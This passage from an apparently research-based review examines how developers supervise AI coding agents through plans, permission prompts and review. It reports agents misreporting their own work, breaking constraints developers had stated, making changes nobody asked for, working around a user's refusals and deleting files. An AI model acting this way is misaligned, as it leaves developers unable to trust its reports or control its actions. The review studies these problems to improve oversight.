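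The 12% is therefore a share of the problems people noticed, not an estimate of how often agents make hidden assumptions. The figure for gaps in the request is also less certain than the rest. Human checkers agreed that 93% of a sample of episodes were genuine, but the model's label for the cause matched the experts' in only 72% of cases. More than a quarter of the sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

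An even more common problem, seen in 38% of episodes, was that agents broke a constraint the developer had stated. Some agents ignored instructions to mark a task as done only after the developer had approved it. A clarifying question can't prevent this, because the agent already has the answer. Even after explaining that old clients must keep the full list, the developer still has to check the code.

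The agent misreported its own work in 23% of episodes, for example by claiming success too early (one episode could belong to several groups). This makes it riskier to skip the plan and rely on the agent's closing summary.

### Plan files in public projects

Approval logs record the number of plans but not their contents. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) looked for plans that developers had saved alongside their code. On 14 May 2026, they scanned 36,710 GitHub projects for Markdown files in the plan folders of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. They found only 85 plans across 10 projects, and 66 of the plans came from one project.

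A search of public projects can't measure how many developers plan, because Claude Code and Cursor save plans in the user's home directory by default. Developers may also save plans in other project folders or delete them after use.

The saved plans were mostly instructions for doing the work. Of the 85 files, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 listed files and locations, and 40 covered testing. Only 21 had a section on design constraints and decisions, where a reader might expect to find the choice between offsets and cursors.

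Abubakar and colleagues identified nine categories, none of them for assumptions or open questions. They also didn't observe plans supporting requirements clarification or the exploration of different designs. This fits the concern that plans present one chosen approach as settled. But the researchers gave each plan a single label for its main purpose and sorted its contents by section, so they could easily have missed a line such as "assume all clients can handle pages" inside an implementation step. The developers may also have settled open questions in the chat before the agent wrote the plan.

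The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes nearly four minutes to read and the longest takes about 22, not counting time to check files or think about what might be missing. A developer who approves a plan like this within a few seconds probably hasn't read it all, whereas a few seconds is enough to read a command to run the tests.

Developers rarely updated the saved files. Of the 85, 78 appeared in only one commit, and Abubakar and colleagues describe most of them as temporary records of a task. Few could have served as the running record that Anthropic's training lesson recommends.

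The most pressing open question, according to Abubakar and colleagues, is whether plan files affect outcomes at all. They suggest taking the project that supplied most of the files and comparing how long changes with and without a plan took to merge, and how often developers later reversed them. The comparison would need to account for each change's author and size. One developer contributed 64 of that project's 66 plans, so without adjusting for authorship, the results might mainly reflect how that person works.

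## Interviews, surveys and observation of developers at work

Researchers have to ask developers or watch them work to learn why they approved a prompt. A usage log records the approval, but not whether the developer recognised a harmless command, trusted the agent or was late for a release.

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed developers fixing open issues with Cursor. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed developers using their usual agent, then analysed discussions on Reddit. The other two studies relied on self-reports. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) asked how developers supervise agents from start to finish, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked mainly about permission requests.

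| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues | 19 developers at one company, early 2025 | Invitations to recent contributors to open-source projects that the company manages | Most were new to coding agents and worked by remote control on a researcher's computer |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 regular users of agents, July and August 2025 | Professional contacts and referrals | 12 worked at the researchers' own company, and participants gave agents fairly small tasks |
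| Park and colleagues | 19 experienced developers, plus 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026 | University forums, South Korean developer communities and LinkedIn | Each person coded for only about 40 minutes, and the threads were unusually rich in talk about supervision |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewees in summer 2026, then 115 survey respondents | Professional contacts, Reddit, social networks and referrals | Unpaid volunteers, perhaps with strong views on permissions, described their own behaviour |

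None of these samples is random, so the percentages below describe the participants and only hint at what other developers do.

### How people answer permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues built their survey from the interviews, turning the habits that interviewees described into options that respondents could tick. Of the 115 respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. They reported handling requests in these ways, and could choose more than one:

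| Reported habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skims them | 34% |
| Checks the file that the request names | 32% |
| Looks mainly at the command or title | 25% |
| Approves by default | 21% |

Fewer than half of respondents said they read requests carefully, but 70% said they paid close attention to permissions when the survey asked about attention in general. Both can be true of someone who skims most prompts and stops at the alarming ones. But people also tend to describe themselves generously, so the answers to the more specific question are probably more accurate.

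In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agent was doing. But almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it aloud, described only partial understanding or none.

The interviews suggest several reasons why people stop reading permission requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Some also relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, which is a much better reason. In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, and the decline Anthropic measured among its paid testers is consistent with this.

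People still slow down for some requests. About 77% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Many also have fixed limits:

- **Sensitive data:** 62% would never give an agent access to it, and 59% would never give access to email or other personal information.
- **Administrator rights:** 56% would never grant root or sudo access, which lets a program change almost anything on the computer.
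- **Deletion:** 23% would never allow it, and 69% are less likely to allow it than other requests.

By contrast, 98% of respondents are more willing to grant read-only access, and just over 80% are more willing when the agent works in an isolated environment or on a clearly limited set of files.

In Yan's experiment, people often approved kinds of actions they had ruled out before the prompt appeared. Nobody checked whether the survey respondents keep to the limits they stated.

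Even if they do, these rules mostly guard against damage. About two thirds of respondents are also less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. But the edit to `products.py` that gives old clients only one page does fit the task, so someone who followed every rule on the list would approve it.

### Approving again and again without wanting to

Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. The user may have been tired or in a hurry. Some researchers are building permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions, and such a system might take a long run of approvals as an instruction to stop asking.

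A developer who has promised pagination by Friday evening might approve twenty database commands that afternoon without reading them. A system that learns from approvals could treat these as evidence that the developer is happy for the agent to run database commands. On Monday, it could then let through, without a prompt, a command that changes the live product table. The developer never decided to allow this and had approved Friday's commands only to finish the work.

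Developers may also approve actions because the agent has earned their trust. In the survey, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. A developer who has seen the same test command run safely thirty times has good reason to stop reading it. High approval rates in usage logs are hard to interpret because the logs record an approval the same way whether the developer was bored, facing a deadline or trusting the agent for good reason.

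The interviews are good evidence that people sometimes approve for the wrong reasons, but they can't show how often. A system that learns from approvals therefore has no reliable way to discount the careless ones. Asking the user outright whether a permission should become permanent would be safer, although a person who clicks "don't ask again" may only want the prompts to stop.

### Doing more than the user asked

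One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and rewrote the project's README. Neither agent had necessarily broken a permission rule, since the users had allowed them to work in those places, but the users didn't want these changes.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission system should separate what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do. Permissions cover a kind of action or a part of the computer, so they can allow changes that the user didn't intend for a particular task. For example, if the developer lets an agent edit any file in the shop's project, an agent asked to paginate the product list could also paginate the order list for consistency, and no prompt would appear.

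The interviews include only a few such stories, but Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues counted similar cases in their sessions with Cursor. About half of the prompts didn't ask for a code change but for something else, such as an explanation of existing code or a test run. The agent changed code after 38% of those prompts. One participant was pleased that it had "anticipated what I wanted to do". Another had to reject the changes and write a second prompt telling the agent to do only what the first prompt had asked. In a worse case, the agent ran new tests that nobody had requested, which deleted the log of test results a participant was reading.

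That figure comes from Cursor running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often today's agents overstep. The interviewees in 2026 still described the same kind of problem.

A developer who looks at which files changed can spot extra work, because the order list shouldn't be among them. But they can't spot a hidden assumption about old clients this way, because the agent edits only the file it was supposed to edit.

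A refusal can also fail to convey what the user means. One interviewee who was debugging with Codex refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with them.

Agents are designed to look for another way when the user blocks an action, and often that is what the user wants. But a refusal can be meant to rule out either one command or a whole approach. If a developer refuses to let the agent test pagination on the live product database, it might write a script that downloads the same products through the live website. The developer may have objected only to the database command, or may have wanted to keep the tests away from the live system altogether. Salerno and colleagues want tools to offer both kinds of refusal. Until tools do, a developer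 can type the wider restriction, which gives the model much more information than a click.

### Reading the plan instead of the code

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use when checking an agent's finished work, one of which bears directly on plan approval. Participants treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, so if the plan looked good, they assumed the code was good too.

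One participant said he looked at the plan and raised anything he disliked, and added, "I don't care what it does in between." Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five of their 17 interviewees for this habit and regard it as a practical response to having more code than anyone can read. Participants had often spent a lot of time on the plan, discussing the structure with the agent, questioning its choices and sometimes writing the key piece of code to show what they wanted, so they reasonably expected the result to match.

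The shortcut works only if the plan contains every decision that matters and the agent carries out each one as written.

Suppose a pagination change involves ten decisions that matter to the developer. The plan lists seven, and the agent follows six of them. A developer who reads only the plan is right about six decisions, wrong about one and unaware of the other three. If the plan specifies offsets but the agent switched to cursors, the developer may tell a partner's engineers to expect page numbers. The developer also won't think to tell the partner about old clients if the plan doesn't mention them.

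The participants knew that their plans left things out. One said that a high-level plan produces high-level code, and gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write a route with three stops, whereas good code would also let the user set how long the break lasts. But another participant said that developers don't always know in advance how much detail an agent needs, so they can add only the details they know are missing.

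Another of the four shortcuts was to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Tests written by someone who understands the requirements could catch mistakes caused by a weak plan. But when the agent writes both the code and the tests from the same plan, anything missing from the plan is also missing from the tests. One participant argued that people must take full responsibility for the tests before they stop reading the code.

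Participants also trusted agents more on subjects they knew less about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

These interviews took place in the summer of 2025, mostly with Microsoft employees who had generous access to the latest tools. The interviews show that experienced users rely on the plan, but Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't compare any plans with the code that followed, so the interviews can't show how often plans mislead these users.

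### How closely agents follow a plan

The nearest measurement comes from a benchmark study, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, on real software issues. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix.

They scored how well each run followed the plan by combining three fractions:

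- **Coverage:** the share of the planned phases that took place.
- **Order:** the share of the planned phases that first appeared in the right sequence.
- **Additions:** the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases either planned or carried out. One unplanned phase on top of the four gives 4/5.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. For example, an agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the fix without writing any tests has covered two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Only those two phases are in order, so order is also 0.5. There are no additions, so the last fraction is 1. The score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

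The four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped or reordered phases but added almost nothing. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, followed the phases in order but did a lot of extra work. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Someone who read only the plan would think GPT-5 mini had written tests that it skipped, and wouldn't know about Devstral-small's extra work.

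Scores for following the plan were higher in runs that solved the issue. This alone doesn't prove that following the plan helps, because hard issues may make an agent both depart from its plan and fail. But Liu and colleagues also varied the instructions. Removing the standard plan lowered the success rate, and repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures and raised success. One likely reason repetition helps is that a long run fills the model's context with error messages and file contents, and the opening instructions lose influence. On a second, harder set of issues, the scores were 13% lower on average.

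This is good evidence that an agent can fail to follow a plan in its instructions, but it doesn't give a failure rate for plans that users approve. The plan was generic, no developer had discussed or accepted it, and the models were older or smaller than the best ones now sold. The score also measures phases of work, not design decisions, so an agent could complete all four phases in order and score a perfect 1 even if it used cursors where the developer had chosen offsets.

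Developers report that agents depart from their plans. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues analysed, some described agents that changed the success criteria partway through or began to build on their own earlier assumptions in a long session. One developer checked every finished change for work that wasn't in the plan. The logs in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also contain many broken constraints, but only those that a developer noticed, and a developer who reads only the plan notices fewer. None of these sources measures how often agents depart from plans that users have approved.

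### Putting the effort into the plan

Park and colleagues found that developers concentrate their supervision in planning so that they have less to do later. In the Reddit threads behind this finding, developers said that a good plan let them leave the agent alone for longer and correct it less often. One claimed that a tight plan for the architecture and tests let the agent finish the whole job in a single pass.

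Many developers used the agent to improve the plan as well as to carry it out. Some drafted a plan themselves and asked the agent to look for anything they had missed. Others described a feature and told the agent to interview them about it until it had no questions left. The model usually asks questions only if it happens to notice a gap. An instruction to interview the developer makes it look for gaps, though it may still miss some assumptions.

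Developers also use more than one model for planning. One developer asked two models to plan the same feature, then had each borrow good ideas from the other's plan. Another had Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it, and passed the criticism back and forth until the two models agreed. If one model plans pagination with offsets and the other with cursors, even a developer who has never heard of cursors learns that there is a choice to make.

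One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. That confidence is reasonable for facts that both agents can check in the code, but agreement adds little when the missing fact is outside it, because comparing answers reveals only gaps on which the agents differ. For example, if neither agent knows that a partner copies the whole catalogue every night, both may plan to send old clients a single page, and their agreement would make the plan look safer than it is.

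In many of the plans in the threads, developers also listed things the agent must not start, rewrite or break. One wrote a "change contract" that named the files the agent could edit and the behaviour it had to preserve. Such lists are good at preventing unwanted extra work, because a rule like "do not change the order list" is easy to check afterwards. They can also protect old clients, but only if the developer remembers to include them.

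In the first 30 threads, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents. Of these, 366 concerned reviewing finished work, 230 updating instructions and other reusable material, and 204 planning. These counts measure what people wrote about rather than how they spent their time, but they give little reason to think that planning has replaced review or takes up most of developers' supervision.

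The threads are also a selective source. Park and colleagues began with 41,757 posts, had a model mark passages about supervision, and kept the threads with the most marked passages. This favours people who think a lot about their methods and enjoy explaining them over developers who approve the first plan and have less to post about.

A more basic problem with asking developers about plan review is that they can't report wrong assumptions they never noticed. One Reddit user wrote that planning had solved a lot of problems before any code existed. That may well be true, since developers can remember the problems a plan brought up. But if a plan exposed four bad assumptions and hid a fifth, the developer would still honestly report that planning worked. Interviews and forum posts are therefore evidence of what people believe they gain from reviewing plans, but they can't be used to measure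 what share of the wrong assumptions people catch.

The developers whom Park and colleagues observed in person were more cautious. One said that a plan can't capture everything he wants, because some of it gets compressed and the agent guesses at the rest. He found those guesses only when he reviewed the result. Another said that when the agent's work was wrong, it was usually because he had left something out of his instructions. Both understood part of what they wanted only once they had something to look at.

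Developers may also be starting to share more of the planning with agents. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) used what four well-known programmers, including Ronacher, had written about their use of agents in 2025 to predict who would do various development tasks. They then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. Among the 171 who regularly used coding agents, only two predictions were clearly wrong. In both cases, the four programmers had kept the work for themselves, while respondents now shared it with the agent. One of the two involved planning.

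This comparison is weak evidence of a trend, because it is between four prominent writers and a much broader group, most of them in Germany. The respondents still agreed overwhelmingly that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, which would make developers responsible for plans they only partly wrote.

### From watching the agent to leaving it alone

In the sessions that Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues ran in early 2025, developers watched the agent live for 84% of their prompts as it searched the project, opened files and made edits, although Cursor would have let them do something else meanwhile. When the agent changed code, they read the changed lines afterwards in 67% of cases and its written explanation in 31%. For 23% of all prompts, they checked the agent's work only by watching it.

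Developers in the later studies describe a different routine. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that their participants rarely monitored agents in real time and most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning. By 2026, Park and colleagues saw developers wait so often that they made waiting a separate stage of supervision. Some developers planned the next task while the agent worked, and one said he might "just watch YouTube". Others occasionally read along and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong.

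In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when they need to, and 52% check the result at the end. Half set limits in advance, and 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so many probably do all of these on different days. Forty-two percent said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, they are tired, or there is too much of it.

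Improvements in agents may explain part of the difference in how closely developers watched them, since a two-minute run is easier to follow than a two-hour one. But both samples came largely or entirely from Microsoft, and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues took place only months after the Cursor sessions. Agents can't have changed enough in that time to explain so large a difference.

The setting probably explains more. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues gave participants an hour, had them think aloud while a researcher listened, and told them to concentrate on the issue. Few people would open YouTube under those conditions. Most participants had never used a coding agent, although the three who knew Cursor watched code changes as often as the rest. The interviewees, by contrast, were regular users describing their ordinary working days from memory, and they gave agents small tasks that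 finished quickly. A fair comparison would require observing the same developers for a year or more without a researcher in the room.

The 2025 sessions also do not show that watching works well. Participants produced a fix they were happy with for 16 of 29 issues, excluding four they dropped for outside reasons. Developers who gave the agent a whole issue at once succeeded with 38% of issues, compared with 83% for those who broke the issue into steps and checked each one. The numbers are small, and developers may have chosen the method to suit the issue, but working in steps gave them a chance to correct the agent before it built on a mistake. It is unknown whether they caught more of its wrong assumptions, because the researchers recorded what participants looked at and whether the fix satisfied them, but had no list of the agent's assumptions.

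## Complaints and working habits reported by users

Complaints on a vendor's forum often include details that a survey doesn't collect, such as the version number, the model and what appeared on the screen. A single good report can prove that a failure happens and show how, but even many reports can't establish how often it happens. Cursor's failures are easy to document because its staff answer complaints on a public forum, but that doesn't mean it is the least reliable product.

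### Questions the agent didn't ask

The Cursor user ForumDragon waited several minutes for four explanations of a bug, three of which were impossible. Staff later also recommended using side chats, a version 3.11 feature for discussing a problem without starting a full plan, and telling the agent to ask one question at a time. The thread doesn't show whether either suggestion helped.

Another user thought that facts which rule out an explanation belong in the project's written rules. That works for permanent facts, such as which database the shop uses, if someone thinks to write them down, but not for temporary ones, such as whether the partner's server was down when the bug appeared.

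In *Let agent ask questions in agent mode*, a user pointed out that a plan doesn't cover every decision, and wanted to choose which types of action need clarification before the agent continues. A developer could, for example, require clarification before any change to what existing clients receive. The agent would still have to recognise such a change, but it would have an explicit rule to apply.

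### Questions and comments that got lost

*Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode* describes a problem on a Mac running Cursor 3.5.17, built on 20 May 2026. The agent kept asking questions and silently skipping them, and they appeared only after the user told it to ask again. The user noticed because they had told the agent to ask questions. Someone who had only requested a feature might have seen a finished plan and not realized that any questions had been skipped.

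A second user in the thread reported that in Agent mode with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent went ahead on its own after a few minutes without an answer. This user often runs several sessions at once and never wants an agent to follow its own recommendation without confirmation.

Staff called the first report part of a known class of bugs. They later wrote that they had shipped several fixes to how plan-mode questions appear, and asked the first user to test again. Their proposed test checks only whether questions appear, not whether an unanswered question still expires.

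Comments from the user can get lost too. In *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, wtfrank describes a problem with version 1.1.7 of agy, a terminal agent from Google. Twice in one week, wtfrank sent comments on a proposed change, and the agent proposed exactly the same change again. When asked to address the comments, it spent 10 to 15 turns searching the code and the conversation for them. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the fault and asked which operating system and prompts wtfrank had used.

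VS Code blocks approval until developers submit or clear their comments, but this wouldn't help if the software lost the comments afterwards. wtfrank noticed the fault because the proposal hadn't changed. If an agent revised a long plan in response to four comments and lost the fifth, about old clients, the developer could easily miss the omission.

Users may also find no way to approve a plan. In *opencode + LM studio + plan = sad*, a user of the open-source agent opencode started with a plan because the agent had edited settings for the wrong part of the screen when working without one. The plan was good, but the user found no button to leave plan mode. When they asked how to copy the plan, the agent suggested a command that only made it repeat the plan a third time. Cursor users had reported the opposite problem, with the agent starting to code from a plan nobody had accepted.

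### Plans and questions nobody wanted

Users of Google's Antigravity editor make opposite complaints in the Google forum thread *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*. One couldn't find the plan mode button and said that asking the agent to plan first didn't always work. Another wanted to turn plans off because the agent sometimes made one unasked. This user's detailed prompts already contain a plan, and the user doesn't want the agent to drift from it. Automatic planning helps people who type hurried requests, but people who have already made a plan then have to check the agent's plan against their own.

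Supporters of question tools complain about needless questions too. Jorge Coca, an engineering manager who recommends AskUserQuestion in Very Good Ventures' *Stop Guessing, Start Asking* (2026), doesn't want the agent to interview him before adding a simple check to a function, or to ask whether to name a variable `userId` or `user_id`. He also finds multiple choice constraining when he is still exploring a half-formed idea. His company sells software development, so the article's praise is partly promotion, but he had no obvious commercial reason to include the complaints. Dan_B, the Cursor user whom staff advised to forbid questions altogether, made similar complaints.

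### Turning the prompts off

Too many permission prompts can also put people off plan review. Ronacher had run Claude Code with all permissions from the start, but in early versions plan mode didn't inherit them and "asked for approval all the time". He therefore never really used it, though he was happy to work on a plan with the agent.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what can go wrong when people approve too much. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files. Of these, 97 concerned Claude Code, 61 Codex, 37 Cursor, 32 Gemini and 28 Copilot, and the remaining 35 concerned eight other products. Devin, which works in the cloud, isn't among the five they name; they concentrated on agents that run on the user's own computer.

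Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet led to any demonstrated damage. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

They looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review:

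- **The model** contributed to 168 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive.
- **The harness** contributed to 218, for example by blocking one delete command but not another with the same effect.
- **User review** contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

These groups overlap because one report can have several causes. The three main figures add up to 491, well above 290. The 80 and 31 add up to 111, so at least six reports belong to both.

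One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run `python3 setup.py`. Whoever wrote or altered that file could have made it delete a folder or copy the user's passwords, and the prompt would read the same, as with `python check_pages.py`. The request looks routine because a file with that name traditionally installs a Python package.

A prompt can also show too much. One user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. It also offered not to ask again for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Choosing that option would have allowed further `sed -i` edits without a prompt.

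Users can regret a permission that made sense when they gave it. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The reports make that believable, and survey respondents also described tiring of prompts, but a collection of failures can't show how often this happens or how much riskier automatic approval is. The 80 cases are about 28% of the reports, and Anthropic's logs show that 25% of Claude Code sessions start with nearly all prompts off. The similarity of these figures doesn't mean that turning prompts off makes almost no difference, because the reports cover many products, include weaknesses that never harmed anyone, and may not always mention the user's settings.

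It's also uncertain how many of the 80 users would have refused the harmful action if they had seen a prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

The reports also overrepresent damage that people can see. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, the user had noticed it immediately in 83%. Users easily notice missing files but may not notice that a partner's stock list is incomplete, so hidden assumptions of that kind would seldom appear in a collection like this.

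Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most prompts with a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user reviews them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it, and the user gets a prompt only for sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. They also undid the damage themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so the user could have caught them only in the final review. The same would apply to a wrong decision about old clients.

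### Who wants plan mode, and who only wants a plan

Supporters of plan mode want a check before the agent writes any code. According to Anthropic's training lesson, changing course at that stage takes less work because it means editing a document. UCSB Library's *Planning*, a university course, recommends the mode for resolving ambiguities and redirecting overeager agents. Students in the course plan after an exercise in which the agent controlled the whole process.

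Some of the best-known objections are to the built-in plan mode, not to planning. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) never lets the agent write code until he has approved a written plan, but he dismisses plan mode and keeps his own files. He first has the agent study the relevant code and write a report, `research.md`, which he checks for misunderstandings. Then he asks for a `plan.md`, opens it in his editor and adds notes where something is wrong. He tells the agent to revise the plan but not implement it yet, and repeats the notes and revision one to six times.

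One of his sample requests is nearly the same as the pagination task. It is for a plan, based on the actual code, to move a list from offset to cursor pagination. It specifies the method, but not the page size or what old clients should receive.

Tane's notes on his agent's plans are good evidence that a plan can expose hidden assumptions. He had used Claude Code for about nine months when he described this method. In one plan, the agent had set each item in a list to public or private, and he wrote that the setting belonged to the whole list. In another, it had marked something as optional that wasn't, and he corrected it in two words. If he had found these mistakes in the finished code, he might have had to undo everything built on them. He doesn't count the wrong assumptions he missed, so his account can't show what share the notes catch.

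When the plan is right, he tells the agent to implement all of it without stopping. He still tests and corrects the result, but he has given up almost every pause during the coding, so he can't fix anything the plan missed until he reviews the work.

Ronacher similarly has the agent ask him clarifying questions, answers them in his own editor and revises a Markdown file with the agent until he is reasonably happy with it. After reading Claude Code's planning prompt, he concluded that users could get much the same behaviour, apart from the approval dialog at the end, by typing instructions. He feels more in control with a file he can see and edit, and doesn't see why he should have to switch the interface to another mode to plan, but he accepts that other people like plan mode.

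Anthropic has dealt with part of this complaint since Ronacher wrote in December 2025. According to Bitovi's training page *CC- Plan Mode*, `/plan open` now opens the plan in the user's editor. In April 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Ultraplan, which lets users comment on individual sections of a plan in the browser. These features bring the built-in mode closer to what Tane and Ronacher do by hand, but no closer to the ordinary conversation without a mode that Ronacher wants.

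### Doubts about planning everything first

Other critics think a detailed plan can do harm. In *joy and curiosity 69*, Thorsten Ball quotes the programmer Kent Beck, who finds it bizarre to write a whole specification first, as if nobody would learn anything while building. Ball admits that a lot depends on how people plan. He works for Amp, whose coding agent competes with Claude Code and Cursor.

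Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who has described his work with Amp in detail, wanted to add a new element to an app's window but didn't yet know how it should look or behave. He asked the agent to plan only the interface, without writing any code, and left the rest of the feature for later. He reasoned that he couldn't expect an agent to build something he couldn't yet describe. Similarly, developers told Park and colleagues that they understood some of their requirements only once they had something to look at.

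In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) reports watching 10 to 15 job candidates build a small app with AI tools. Those who planned longer produced longer and more complex implementations. He calls the correlation almost perfect but gives no figures, and he says his explanation for it may be wrong.

He thinks the developer and the model encourage each other. The model proposes an impressive architecture, the developer likes the sound of it, and neither one checks whether a small app needs it. Candidates often got stuck on technologies when they should have explained who would use the app and how reliable it had to be. In the product list example, a developer and an agent could spend twenty minutes designing a cache and produce a plan full of decisions that leaves out the most important matter, the partner's nightly copy.

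The correlation may also exist because ambitious candidates both plan more and build more, or because a job interview rewards looking sophisticated. But even if Kellogg is right about the cause, he writes that the problem isn't inherent to plan mode, and his remedy is to tell the agent more about the users and the circumstances first.

Runpod's *is plan mode worth it?* tested the mode with Claude Code on 22 tasks in real software projects, with five runs per mode. The company concludes that it costs more, takes longer and doesn't improve accuracy. These are two of the tasks:

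| Task | No plan | Plan, then resume | Plan, then clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a command to uv, a Python tool | Score 95, $1.47, 8.0 minutes | Score 97, $2.99, 12.1 minutes | Score 97, $2.87, 13.1 minutes |
| Add a programming interface to Bun, a JavaScript tool | Score 95, $3.01, 13.9 minutes | Score 86, $4.78, 15.6 minutes | Score 95, $5.46, 20.0 minutes |

On the first task, the plan roughly doubled the cost for two extra points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with five runs. This is a useful warning against planning every well-defined task. But if each task had five runs in each of the three modes, there were 330 runs, so probably no one annotated the plans as Tane does. The test therefore seems to measure how much writing a plan helps the agent, rather than how much a developer's corrections help.

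### How Amp works without a plan mode

Ronacher wrote in December 2025 that Amp was removing its plan mode, and linked to a post by Beyang Liu of Amp. Amp's *News* (2026), a dated list of announcements, records the end of several other features, including the agent's to-do list in January 2026, but has no entry for plan mode. Amp's *Introduction* gives the general rule: "If we don't use and love a feature, we kill it." Amp's reasons for removing plan mode can only be inferred from what it has written about related decisions.

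Amp users can still get a plan by asking for one. Amp's *Appendix to the Owner's Manual* includes a sample prompt for planning how to add live chat to an app without writing code yet. This is close to Ronacher's method, and both depend on the model following the instruction.

Amp also announced in May, in *Amp, Rebuilt* (2026), that its agent would no longer ask before running tools unless the user had configured permissions. Amp argues that because models now write throwaway scripts and chain commands, it is nearly impossible to tell from a command's text whether it will destroy something, so checking gives a false sense of security. Users who want a permission policy can build one as a plugin. The same post includes a sample plugin that lets the agent ask the user a multiple-choice question.

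Zhong and colleagues see the same fault in most prompts, but they want software to control what commands do to files, while Amp leaves users without any check unless they set one up.

Amp's objection to approving edits is stronger. In its *Frequently Ignored Feedback*, Amp refuses requests to let users approve each edit, because the agent then can't improve its first draft by running tests and reading the errors. It advises users to write more detailed prompts instead. In a 2025 talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Liu added that if a proposed edit is wrong, the agent has already done work in the wrong direction. That is a good argument against reviewing edits one at a time, but it also supports reviewing a plan, because users can do so before the agent does that work.

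Even detailed prompts leave gaps for the model to fill. Amp wrote in a post of 25 April 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026), that when a task was vague, Claude Opus 4.6 would often infer what was missing, make a plan and start work. This was sometimes useful, but the model could also end up "confidently solving a nearby problem" instead of the user's.

Other companies have done the opposite. Kipruto and colleagues announced plan mode for Google's Gemini CLI in March 2026, three months after Ronacher's post. In this mode, the agent asks questions to clarify the user's goals before it proposes a strategy. Amp has changed its mind about when a user's new messages should reach the agent. In May, it made them wait until the agent had finished, because it thought newer models needed fewer interruptions. In September, according to Amp, it changed the default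 again so that messages reach the agent while it is still working.
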